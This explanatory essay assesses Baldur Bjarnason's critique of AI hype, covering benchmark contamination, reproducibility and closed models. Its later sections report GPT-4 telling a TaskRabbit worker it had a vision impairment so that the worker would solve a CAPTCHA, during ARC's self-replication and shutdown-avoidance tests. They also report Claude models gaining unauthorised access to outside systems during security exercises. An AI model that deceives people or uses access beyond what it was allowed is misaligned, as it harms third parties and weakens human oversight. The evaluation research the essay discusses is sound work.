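# Baldur Bjarnason on methodological flaws and hype in AI research

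## Who Baldur Bjarnason is and what he argues

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer, consultant and writer. He wrote *The Intelligence Illusion* (2023), a book about the risks businesses run when they adopt generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of text, images or other material to produce new material of the same kind. Bjarnason argues that most of the published evidence for what these systems can do is closer to marketing than to science. The companies that make or sell AI systems profit from large claims, and outsiders usually lack the data and access to check them. He began publishing this argument in early 2023 and was still making it in 2026.

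### Background and books

Baldur Bjarnason lives in Hveragerði, in the south of Iceland. He offers his services as a consultant on his home page, where he says he has made websites for more than twenty-five years. He explains in *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* that he studied interactive media in Britain and never had a formal computer science education. He has a PhD, and he says he applies the research methods he learned while earning it to his freelance work, much of it in publishing and education. His first non-fiction book, *Out of the Software Crisis*, uses systems thinking (the study of how the parts of an organisation act on one another) to explain why software projects keep failing even with good people and good tools.

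Bjarnason came to generative models through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. When GitHub announced it, he was already looking into machine learning, methods by which computers learn patterns from data, and had some hope of using machine learning to find bugs. He wanted to know whether Copilot had solved the problems he knew of, and decided that it had not. In *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion*, he says he read hundreds of papers and reached one clear conclusion: "Generative AI does not do what they say."

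The first edition of *The Intelligence Illusion*, which Bjarnason (2023) announced in a note on 28 April, was subtitled "A practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI". A later edition has a blunter subtitle, "Why generative models are bad for business". According to his sales page, that edition has 290 pages, including 38 pages of references.

Bjarnason writes as a practitioner who read the research for a book, and he does not train models or run experiments on them. In January 2024 he recalled that a volunteer editor of *The Intelligence Illusion* had struck out unreferenced claims, and that a circle of researchers, developers and consultants had read the drafts. After the *New York Times* quoted him, he turned down further press requests and sent journalists to people such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the linguist Emily M. Bender, whose expertise he called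 much deeper than his own. His case therefore depends on the studies he cites. Several of his 2023 essays are extracts from the book and end with an invitation to buy it, so a reader who discounts vendors' claims because of their financial interest should discount his too, though perhaps only a little. He reported a few sales a month and remarked that there seemed to be no market for a consultant whose only advice was to wait three years.

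### Some terms

A language model is a generative model that produces text. Its training data is typically a very large collection of text from the web, books and other sources. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. In a passage that the research blog beSpacific reposted, Bjarnason describes the result as a mathematical model of tokens that returns a plausible response to whatever text it gets. He sees no mechanism in it that would produce intelligence, which helps explain why he asks for so much evidence before accepting that a model reasons. His description is fair, but testing is needed to determine what kinds of computation a model can carry out to produce a plausible response.

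Researchers do much of the testing of AI systems with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score and compare them. They often publish the scores in a preprint, a paper made public before, or without, peer review. In peer review, independent experts read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They miss things, partly because they can share an author's assumptions. Bjarnason describes a similar problem with the examination of his doctoral thesis. In a May 2026 essay in his feed, *All Writing*, he recalls realising that the thesis's core argument was wrong but would pass easily because it suited the biases of the people likely to judge it, and he is not proud of how he responded.

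### The argument of May 2023

The fullest short statement of his view is the essay "Beware of AI pseudoscience and snake oil", an extract from the book that Bjarnason (2023) announced in a note of 5 May. The essay moves about a good deal, but one can set out its argument in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Vendors have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their products do, and to make the exaggerations hard to disprove.
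2. Vendors' papers look like science, but many of them appear on company websites or preprint archives without peer review, and without the data or code behind the results.
3. Benchmark scores are often too high because of contamination: the training data already contained the answers.
4. Other researchers often try to get the same results and fail. In the usual term, the results are not reproducible.
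5. Therefore nobody should believe a vendor's claim until independent research supports it.

Bjarnason attributes the failures to reproduce results partly to contamination, in which test questions get into training collections that are too large for anyone to filter properly. He attributes the rest to money and enthusiasm, since the field attracts people who want the results to be true. His main example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that March. He dismisses the company's tests of whether it might be dangerous as theatre, because outsiders could not repeat them. That December, in a comment on an article called *Is AI leading to a reproducibility crisis in science?*, he wrote that AI research had had a "massive reproducibility crisis for years" and that the crisis would spread to other fields as they adopted the tools.

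Some of the premises are stronger than others. A financial incentive is a reason for suspicion, but a company with an excellent product has the same incentive to praise it. Missing review and missing data remove a reason to believe a claim but don't give a reason to think it false. Contamination is a stronger premise because it explains how honest people could get an inflated score. Failed reproductions bear most directly on whether the results are true, though a second team can also fail because it lacks the original code or enough computing power.

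Together, they make a decent case for withholding belief. They do not fully support the essay's bolder prediction that many of the industry's claims will turn out wrong, and they support "does not do what they say" even less. Much of the disagreement about Bjarnason concerns the difference between a claim that no outsider has verified and a claim that is false. The conclusion is also awkward, because if vendors refuse access, independent research may never arrive, and the advice would then be to keep doubting a product even if it works. An ordinary user might reply that they can just try the product. Bjarnason distrusts that too, and he takes up the point in his 2025 essays, including *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*.

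In *My writing on AI; the story so far*, an annotated list from the same month, Bjarnason places the essay beside pieces on productivity studies and on what he calls advocacy research, meaning studies of a product by people who make it or profit from it. He also distrusts the industry's warnings about its own products, and borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, for criticism that accepts a vendor's exaggerated claims and then warns of the dangers that would follow if they were true.

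### What he means by pseudoscience

Bjarnason uses "pseudoscience" to mean work that imitates the style of science, including its paper layout and solemn tone, but omits peer review and any method that could prove the claim wrong. The word usually brings to mind doctrines such as astrology or homeopathy, which persist regardless of the evidence. His criticism is of how people produce and present a claim, so a claim can be pseudoscience in this sense and still be true.

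Bjarnason is not entirely consistent about what makes research pseudoscience. For the field's history of pseudoscience he cites, among other works, an article by Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson on "physiognomic" AI, systems that claim to read a person's character from the face or body. Stark and Hutson object to the idea itself, so publishing the code would not fix the problem. Judging by what he reads, Bjarnason also doesn't seem to consider a paper pseudoscience just because it lacks peer review. In notes from the days around the essay, he recommended a preprint he found interesting, which argued that the "emergent" abilities of language models, those that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, are artefacts of how researchers measure them. He was right not to wait for a journal to publish it. It matters more for his purposes whether outsiders can check the work, which they can do with a preprint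 that has open data but perhaps not with a reviewed paper about a system nobody else can use.

Despite his harsh language, Bjarnason wrote in the essay that he did not think vendors were lying. He called them "true believers" who also stand to make a lot of money if they are right. This fits his argument better than an accusation of fraud would, because a sincere researcher with a contaminated benchmark will report a wrong number in good faith. Questioning that researcher's honesty will not uncover the mistake, but an outside test might.

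### The list of past failures

Bjarnason opens the essay with four cases. IBM promised that its Watson system would transform healthcare and education, but Watson became a costly disaster. Amazon planned to revolutionise recruitment with AI, but scrapped the tool after discovering that it had automated discrimination. None of the AI tools that developers offered against COVID-19 worked well enough to be safe. The Dutch government relied on an AI system to find benefits fraud, and the authorities wrongly took more than a thousand children from their families. Bjarnason's second version of the list, on the companion site *Generative AI: What You Need To Know*, adds a sepsis-detection system that American hospitals had spent millions on and faulty machine translation that led to refused asylum claims.

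These are serious failures, but most of them are little evidence about language models. The recruitment, diagnosis and fraud systems sorted people or predicted something about them rather than generating text. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists whose work Bjarnason often relies on, warn against treating different kinds of AI as the same thing. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's excerpt from *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they imagine a world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, but one side is thinking of bicycles and the other of trucks. Narayanan made the same point in a talk that Seb Murray reported in *How to spot real value in AI*, saying that some tools, especially in hiring, lending and criminal justice, do not work, while others work exactly as their makers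 claim.

Bjarnason draws a similar line himself, in a way that weakens his list. Asked in the interview whether he used any AI, he answered that machine learning is "fantastic" and that generative models are the unreliable ones. Yet most of the failures he lists come from the side of that line he praises. (Translation is the exception, being much closer to what a language model does.)

The cases are better evidence about sellers and buyers. They show that well-funded organisations announced more than they could deliver, that hospitals and governments believed them, and that other people were badly harmed as a result. That pattern could easily recur with a new technology, because the incentives are the same, but a list made up only of failures cannot show how often it recurs. Amazon is an odd fit even here, since by Bjarnason's own account the company found the fault and dropped the tool.

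The psychologist Michael Inzlicht objects to lists like this one on different grounds, arguing that predictive AI should be compared with human decisions, which are also biased and inconsistent. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's book, he concedes the Dutch case and others but says that predictive AI usually does better than people. His argument matters to anyone deciding whether to replace a human procedure, but it does little to answer Bjarnason's complaint that the products fell short of what their sellers promised.

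### Downes's objection

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in educational technology, answered the essay soon after it appeared. He was unimpressed by its list of failures, but he conceded that the field, judged by its corporate research alone, had more to do with "illusion and trade secrets" than with real science. He argued that corporate research was only the part getting attention, and that much of the actual work, apart from scaling up to enormous numbers of processors, came from scientists with open data, testable algorithms and reproducible results. He said he knew this because they worked down the hall from him.

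The objection is right about the essay's wording. Bjarnason wrote that "AI research is poor", without limiting the claim to companies, and some of his best evidence comes from university researchers who looked for errors in their own field and published them. But the work he cites on reproducibility goes back to 2018 and covers academic research as well, so research from a university isn't necessarily sound. Colleagues down the hall are also a small sample. The book's readers were managers deciding whether to buy a product, so the criticism of corporate research was what mattered to them, and Downes agreed with Bjarnason about that.

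### The position in 2026

When a reader of the book asked whether his views on language models had hardened, Bjarnason replied in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026), dated 9 February in his own feed and 28 May in a copy on another site. He wrote that his view of the technology was roughly the same as when the first edition came out. He still thought that the harms clearly outweigh the benefits, and that the models are useful only for a narrow set of tasks, with care. The only software he would recommend was for transcribing speech, but not OpenAI's Whisper, which makes up passages in its transcripts. But his opinion of the technology industry, managers and his fellow developers had hardened. He compared himself to someone who publishes a long list of the dangers of lead paint, mentions in passing a vendor's claim that it might cut costs slightly, and finds that readers care only about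 the saving.

"Roughly the same" is accurate for his list of defects, which still consists of fabrication, insecurity, mediocre output and unpredictable behaviour, but less so for his hopes. In 2023 he called language models "amazing language engines" and wrote in the book's afterword that he saw much potential in the technology. When he launched the second edition, he said that the little optimism in the first had been unwarranted. He also became more suspicious of motives, having earlier described sincere true believers. By January 2024 he was describing many of the perceived gains as illusions "if not outright fraud", and in the 2026 post he says that OpenAI sells Whisper into healthcare while seeming well aware of its flaws.

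Bjarnason's technical judgement has stayed steady because, he argues, the flaws come from the models' design. In *The print edition of The Intelligence Illusion is available for order*, from 2025, he wrote that the flaws were fundamental, and that generative models could become productive in business only if companies invented something completely new, which he thought modern technology companies no longer did. This is a riskier claim than anything in the five steps of 2023, because it concerns what the models can do and not just what anyone has shown. It also overlooks that a model can still fabricate occasionally while solving far harder problems than its predecessors could, and models did improve in that way between 2023 and 2026. The same defects can remain while the harm they do and the model's usefulness change greatly.

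By March 2026 he doubted that arguing would change many minds in his own trade. In an essay on why programmers disagree about language models, he attributed the split to their existing views of the software industry. Those who thought the industry was increasingly successful welcomed a tool that would speed up its progress, while those who, like him, had seen a worsening crisis since about 2007 expected the tool to accelerate the crisis. He wrote that nothing either group said could persuade the other. This view is surprising because in 2023 he had told his readers to wait for the research.

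## Benchmark scores and contaminated training data

A model trained on contaminated data can recall some of a test's answers, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions leaked, and a model gets 95% of those right and 50% of the rest. It scores 63.5%, although it would get only about 50% on a clean test of the same difficulty. The leak adds 13.5 points, which is the leaked share times the difference between the two accuracies (0.30 × 45). If the model got 90% of the unleaked questions right instead, the same leak would add only 1.5 points. Estimating how much of a score is memory therefore requires knowing both how many questions leaked and how the model does on questions it has never seen.

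### What counts as contamination

Contamination is one form of leakage, which covers any flow of information from a test into training. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. That input revealed the answer even though the model had not been trained on the test cases.

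A developer can also tune a model to a well-known test without using the test's questions, for example by training it on similar ones. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 89 coding tasks from a known benchmark, and then on versions with altered requirements or starting code. Its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. It can be hard for outsiders to tell tuning from contamination. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions didn't specify how high or low each voice could go, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading tests check. Choirs have conventional ranges, so this example alone would prove little. But the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, and its predecessor did so on 1.

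A test can measure the wrong skills even if none of its questions leaked into the training data. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) object in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The exam tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at, more than the skills a lawyer uses at work.

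### Bjarnason's claim and its sources

In the May 2023 essay, Bjarnason wrote that AI systems perform well because of contamination and leakage, "not because they are doing any reasoning or problem-solving". He added that GPT-4's performance in exams and benchmarks seemed to be "mostly down to training data contamination". He cited Narayanan and Kapoor for both claims, but his claims go further than theirs.

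Narayanan and Kapoor's post on GPT-4 describes tests using problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The programmer Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and none out of 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different times that year. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only the title of a problem, its response included a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

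This is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised at least parts of the old solutions. Ten problems is a small sample. The recent problems could also have been harder, but a gradual rise in difficulty would not produce a sudden drop in performance where the training data ends.

The evidence of contamination is much weaker for the exams. Narayanan and Kapoor could not sort the exam questions by date, so they could not repeat the experiment. They thought it unlikely that OpenAI had avoided contamination, but wrote that they "can't answer the contamination question with certainty". They also criticised OpenAI's own check. The company took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, searched the training data for exact matches, and rescored the model without the questions that matched. This search would miss a copy of a question with different names and numbers.

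The bar exam, the most famous result, is a poor example for Bjarnason. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred that OpenAI had used a fresh exam. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* reports that OpenAI's search found none of the exam's questions in the training data, but warns that the search could miss a long question if the data contained only part of it. "Mostly" is a claim about how much of the score came from memory, and nobody outside OpenAI had the training data needed to estimate that. OpenAI's published Codeforces score wasn't inflated either, because the company had used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very badly on them.

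Bjarnason's other source, the 2022 paper on leakage, surveys science that uses machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews from 17 fields, which had found errors affecting 329 papers, and sorted the leakage into eight types. They also reanalyzed studies that predicted civil wars. Wherever a complex model had appeared to beat a decades-old statistical method, correcting the leakage removed its advantage. Some studies had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information about the test cases into the training. In a later update, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they raised the count to 30 disciplines and about 650 papers.

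The survey shows that trained researchers often make this mistake and that reviewers miss it, which makes contamination in language-model research more plausible. It is not evidence about whether a language model reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly limited it to studies that use a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim, excluding products and research on machine-learning methods.

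A model can both memorize and reason, just as a student who has seen a third of the exam may also know the subject. But Bjarnason (2023) again treated the two as alternatives in a note of 11 September. He cited the Codeforces result under the question "Can Large Language Models Reason?" and referred the reader to Betteridge's law, the joke that the answer to any headline ending in a question mark is no.

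### Measuring contamination

Most outsiders can't check for contamination by searching the training data for test questions, because the makers keep the data secret. They can instead compare a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To do this, they can split a test by date, as with Codeforces, reword its questions, write new ones, or keep a held-out set that nobody publishes. They can also hide part of a test item and ask the model to guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly far more often on public benchmarks than on newly generated problems.

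Rewording benchmark questions takes little effort, but the results are easy to misread. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. It also reworded 100 questions to refer to their subject indirectly, and the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Some of that fall may not be due to memorization, because indirect questions can be harder. Xiao and Cheng's *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that on one benchmark even clean models did about 21 points worse on the reworded questions.

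Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the loss of a clean model from the loss of the model under test. When they tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, they found an average inflation of about 19 points. Among 47 public models, most of them old by 2026 standards, switching to the reworded questions moved no model more than three places in the ranking. A stable ranking helps a buyer choose between two products, but it doesn't answer Bjarnason's complaint that the scores are too high, because the ranking could stay the same even if every score were inflated.

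*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports the worst recent case. The researchers tested four base models, which have been through the first and largest stage of training but not the later stages that turn models into assistants. They asked each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers, and reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3.

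Marking leaked questions wrong overcorrects, since a model would have got some of them right without having seen them. In the example of the 100 questions, a model whose real level is 50% would score 35%. But the researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer, so they probably missed some contamination. Even with these uncertainties, the differences between models are large. The claim that AI systems do well because of contamination is close to the truth for ERNIE on HumanEval, but there is no sign that it is true of DeepSeek's model on most of the 20 benchmarks.

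### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model has to write a fix that passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and companies routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting those scores, and it advised other developers to do the same.

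The first of its two reasons was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). For instance, some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

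Faulty tests lower a model's score by failing good work, while contamination raises it. If about 82 of the 500 problems are nearly impossible to solve without having seen the answers in training, a model that hasn't seen them can't score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would have come increasingly from models remembering what the faulty tests required. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations of models, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

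This is probably the best single case for Bjarnason's view of benchmarks, because OpenAI, a leading vendor, conceded that progress on a standard coding test increasingly reflected exposure to the answers. It fits his picture of vendors less well, because OpenAI looked for the fault and published examples from its own model. Still, OpenAI perhaps gave up little by dropping the test, since scores had risen only six points in six months. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found contamination to be rarer and milder.

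### Results on unseen questions

By 2026, models could often answer new questions, unlike GPT-4 on the later Codeforces problems. If contamination explained their scores and reasoning played no part, they should have failed. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on engineering problems about the forces in trusses, 98 from textbooks and 102 newly written. Ten of the models did better on the textbook problems, but the median gap was only 1.8 percentage points. New coding tasks were harder. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on tasks that experts had written for unfamiliar codebases, and the models averaged 46.2% on the median task. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a model that only recalled old solutions would do much worse.

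In the most direct test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 research calculations from physics specialists, with unpublished answers that nobody could guess. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search. Without it, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46.

Many of the problems were adapted from published ones, so a model could remember the method but not the answer. One took a calculation from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the four-dimensional version. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas and got it wrong, as one would expect of a system that copied without understanding. GPT-6 Astra changed the equations and got it right. Web access made little difference, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that the models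 have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Memory helped a great deal, but a model that knew the formulas still had to work out the new answer.

Some of the specialists had used AI tools on their problems, and Chandra and colleagues say they cannot rule out leakage. The grading is unusually good evidence against it. They at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then checked and found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. A model that had memorised a leaked answer key would have repeated the key's errors. AI agents also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, which had no known answers to memorise.

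Bjarnason's sentence about reasoning described the systems of early 2023, and it was a fair reading of the evidence for GPT-4 on programming problems. It is wrong as a general explanation of why the leading models of late 2026 score well. However, these results concern tasks with definite answers, and Chandra and colleagues do not think the models can yet run a physics research project by themselves.

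### High scores and unreliable answers

Bjarnason could fall back on the weaker claim that a benchmark score overstates what a user can depend on, and there is good evidence for it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

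Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the questions were new. Small error rates add up. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figures don't measure the error rate on ordinary easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved reading images. For a business that wants to run a model without checking each answer, the lower figure is still more relevant.

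Older benchmarks have the same weakness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about twenty models on questions from six benchmarks, with each question worded several ways. On GSM8K the median model scored 93.8%, but it answered only 77.8% of the questions correctly in every wording. The published wording gave the models no systematic advantage over the alternatives, which suggests that the gap did not come from models memorising contaminated training data. Of the questions the median model failed in their published wording, it answered 64% correctly in at least one other.

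## Studies that outsiders cannot check

Anyone who can use a model can reword a benchmark question and see whether the answer changes. Other checks require the data, the code or a particular version of the model, and companies often withhold these. In the May 2023 essay, Bjarnason treated three different problems as one when he wrote that AI research was "hard or even next to impossible to reproduce".

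Rerunning a study means using its original data and code to check whether they produce the same numbers. Repeating it means using new data or new code to check whether the finding holds. Researchers studying a closed model also need enough access to know what they are testing.

A study can pass one of these checks and fail another. Rerunning a study with leakage, for example, will give the same inflated accuracy every time, although a reader who has the code can look for the leak. A sound study may be impossible to rerun because its data are private medical records. Researchers outside AI companies also withhold data. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* cites a survey of 1,800 papers in BioMed Central's journals whose authors had promised to share their data on request but, for 93% of the papers, did not.

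### A cancer-screening paper without its code

Bjarnason's evidence on missing code includes a dispute about a Google Health study, which *Nature* published in January 2020. The study reported that an AI system could outperform radiologists at finding breast cancer in screening images. BBC News, CBC and CNBC covered it, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the lead critic worked. Later that year, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that nobody outside Google could rebuild the system.

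Google's researchers had withheld the training code, saying it depended on too many internal tools. They thought their written description was detailed enough for others to copy the work. Haibe-Kains and colleagues found large gaps in it. For two of the system's three models, the paper left out the length of training and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. It also omitted the settings for the random alterations to the training images. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that the missing material turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

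This is very close to Bjarnason's charge. But the critics did not show that the result was false, and they thought the system had great potential if clinical trials succeeded. They also suggested ways around the privacy problem. For instance, Google could have released the system's predictions alongside the correct diagnoses, which would have let outsiders recalculate its accuracy without seeing the scans. The paper had passed peer review, but outsiders still couldn't rebuild the system.

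### Closed models as baselines

OpenAI published neither GPT-4 itself nor its training data. Bjarnason quotes Rogers's statement that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied", from *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023). A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare a new one with. Rogers was writing for other researchers in language processing, and she proposed that reviewers should not demand a comparison with any model unless it is open and "reasonably reproducible". She counted a model as open if people can download it, run it offline and share it, and if its makers document the training data for each version. A model is reasonably reproducible if its makers have published enough for someone with the computing power to rebuild it, allowing for some variation.

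Suppose a team's new system beats GPT-4 by three points on some test. The gain might come from the team's new method, from more data, or from a lucky run. GPT-4's score might also be inflated because its training data included the test questions. The team cannot tell which of these happened without knowing how OpenAI built GPT-4. OpenAI may also change the model during the study, or edit the questions and answers on its servers. If the team reports a specific fault, the company can patch that one output without fixing the cause.

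Rogers accepted that GPT-4 showed what level of performance was possible. She also wanted independent research on commercial systems to continue, including studies of whether people check a chatbot's answers. So the sentence Bjarnason quotes is broader than her argument.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, distinguish more carefully between uses of closed models. In their view, a closed model is good enough for showing that something is possible, or for producing a solution that people can verify for themselves. Measuring its performance is possible only in principle, because the researcher must know that the model stays the same between tests. Researchers cannot use its internal workings to explain its behaviour at all. The paper cites a test of recognising prime numbers, in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's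 scores changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

### The danger tests of GPT-4

Bjarnason's main example of uncheckable research is a set of safety tests from before GPT-4's release, which OpenAI describes in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers and gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, that is, set up copies of itself and obtain money and computing power without human help.

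A language model only returns text, so ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that ran the code GPT-4 wrote and let it reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC also tested parts of the job separately, such as installing a language model on a new server, making sensible plans and hiring people for small tasks.

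In one famous trial, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer to the puzzle. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The story is weaker evidence of independent scheming than it sounds, because OpenAI's report says that its examples are "cherry picked", and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's full account describes heavy human help.

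ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In its report, OpenAI calls the risk speculative and says the model was "probably not yet capable" of these things. OpenAI also acknowledges that ARC could not train the model further for the task and never had access to the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. A reliable judgement would require ARC to test that version.

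In Bjarnason's reading, OpenAI told a powerful model to do something dangerous, watched it fail, and wrote up the failure as if the world had been lucky. He said outsiders could not see the training data, run their own tests on a controlled version, or read a peer-reviewed account. "This is theatre, nothing more", he wrote. In *AI summaries are almost certainly unreliable*, he described "theatrical" threat testing as one of several ways AI companies were behaving like cults.

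Bjarnason was right that outsiders couldn't repeat the tests. The GPT-4 report's account of ARC's work doesn't even give the number of attempts the model made. But he was less fair about the content. An outside group ran the tests, with limited access, and the report stated plainly that the model had failed. If OpenAI had wanted to show off the model's power, it would probably have picked a test the model could pass, although the TaskRabbit story did make GPT-4 sound cunning.

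Others later investigated the same question quantitatively. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, succeeded in none of 100 trials on replication tasks, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the results. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at the other tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared two more recent studies of replication, whose findings conflict. Neither showed a model sustaining the whole process without human help. The evidence is still mixed, but the question was a real one that researchers could test.

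### Criti-hype and the incidents of 2026

Bjarnason thinks that warnings of AI catastrophe help to sell AI. He compares them to a carmaker announcing that its new car might be too powerful for the roads. Such warnings are what Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that takes the advertised power for granted. Bjarnason argues in *The polarisation of AI discourse serves nobody except power* that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world share a belief in its abilities. That leaves little room for critics like him, who think the danger comes from relying on products that don't work well enough.

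The idea is useful because it makes a reader ask how the critic knows what the system can do. If the critic's only source is the vendor, the warning is no better founded than the vendor's advertising. But a warning can be true even if it helps the company's sales, and the way to find out is to test the system.

Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents that year, during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what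 they had done.

Some observers again suspected marketing. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased the company's first announcement as a boast that it had beaten OpenAI, which had disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic may well benefit from sounding formidable, but the affected systems belonged to other people. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges, and it is hard to see a government tester's report as Anthropic's marketing.

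These incidents undermine Bjarnason's view that the danger was staged, at least as a general view of such tests. They can't show that GPT-4 was dangerous in 2023, and ARC's results suggest that it wasn't in this respect. They fit much better with another part of the essay, where Bjarnason wrote that connecting GPT-4 to web services was frightening because the system was *not* intelligent. He compared it to letting a random-number generator control the heating during a severe cold snap. The Claude models did misjudge their situation, and they could do harm because people had connected them to the internet by mistake. But a random-number generator could not have broken into anything, while the Claude models worked at their exercises for 10 to 34 hours at a time. Bjarnason's account leaves out the skill that, combined with poor judgement, made the models dangerous.

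### How a preprint becomes news

A reporter can write about a preprint the day it goes online, but checking it would take data, code and perhaps weeks of work. Bjarnason described OpenAI's way of reducing false answers as manually teaching GPT-4 that particular facts were facts. He wrote that this "does wonders" when the main audience is gullible pundits and journalists who don't have time for thorough testing. He thought it could not work in general, because there is no end to the false things a model might say.

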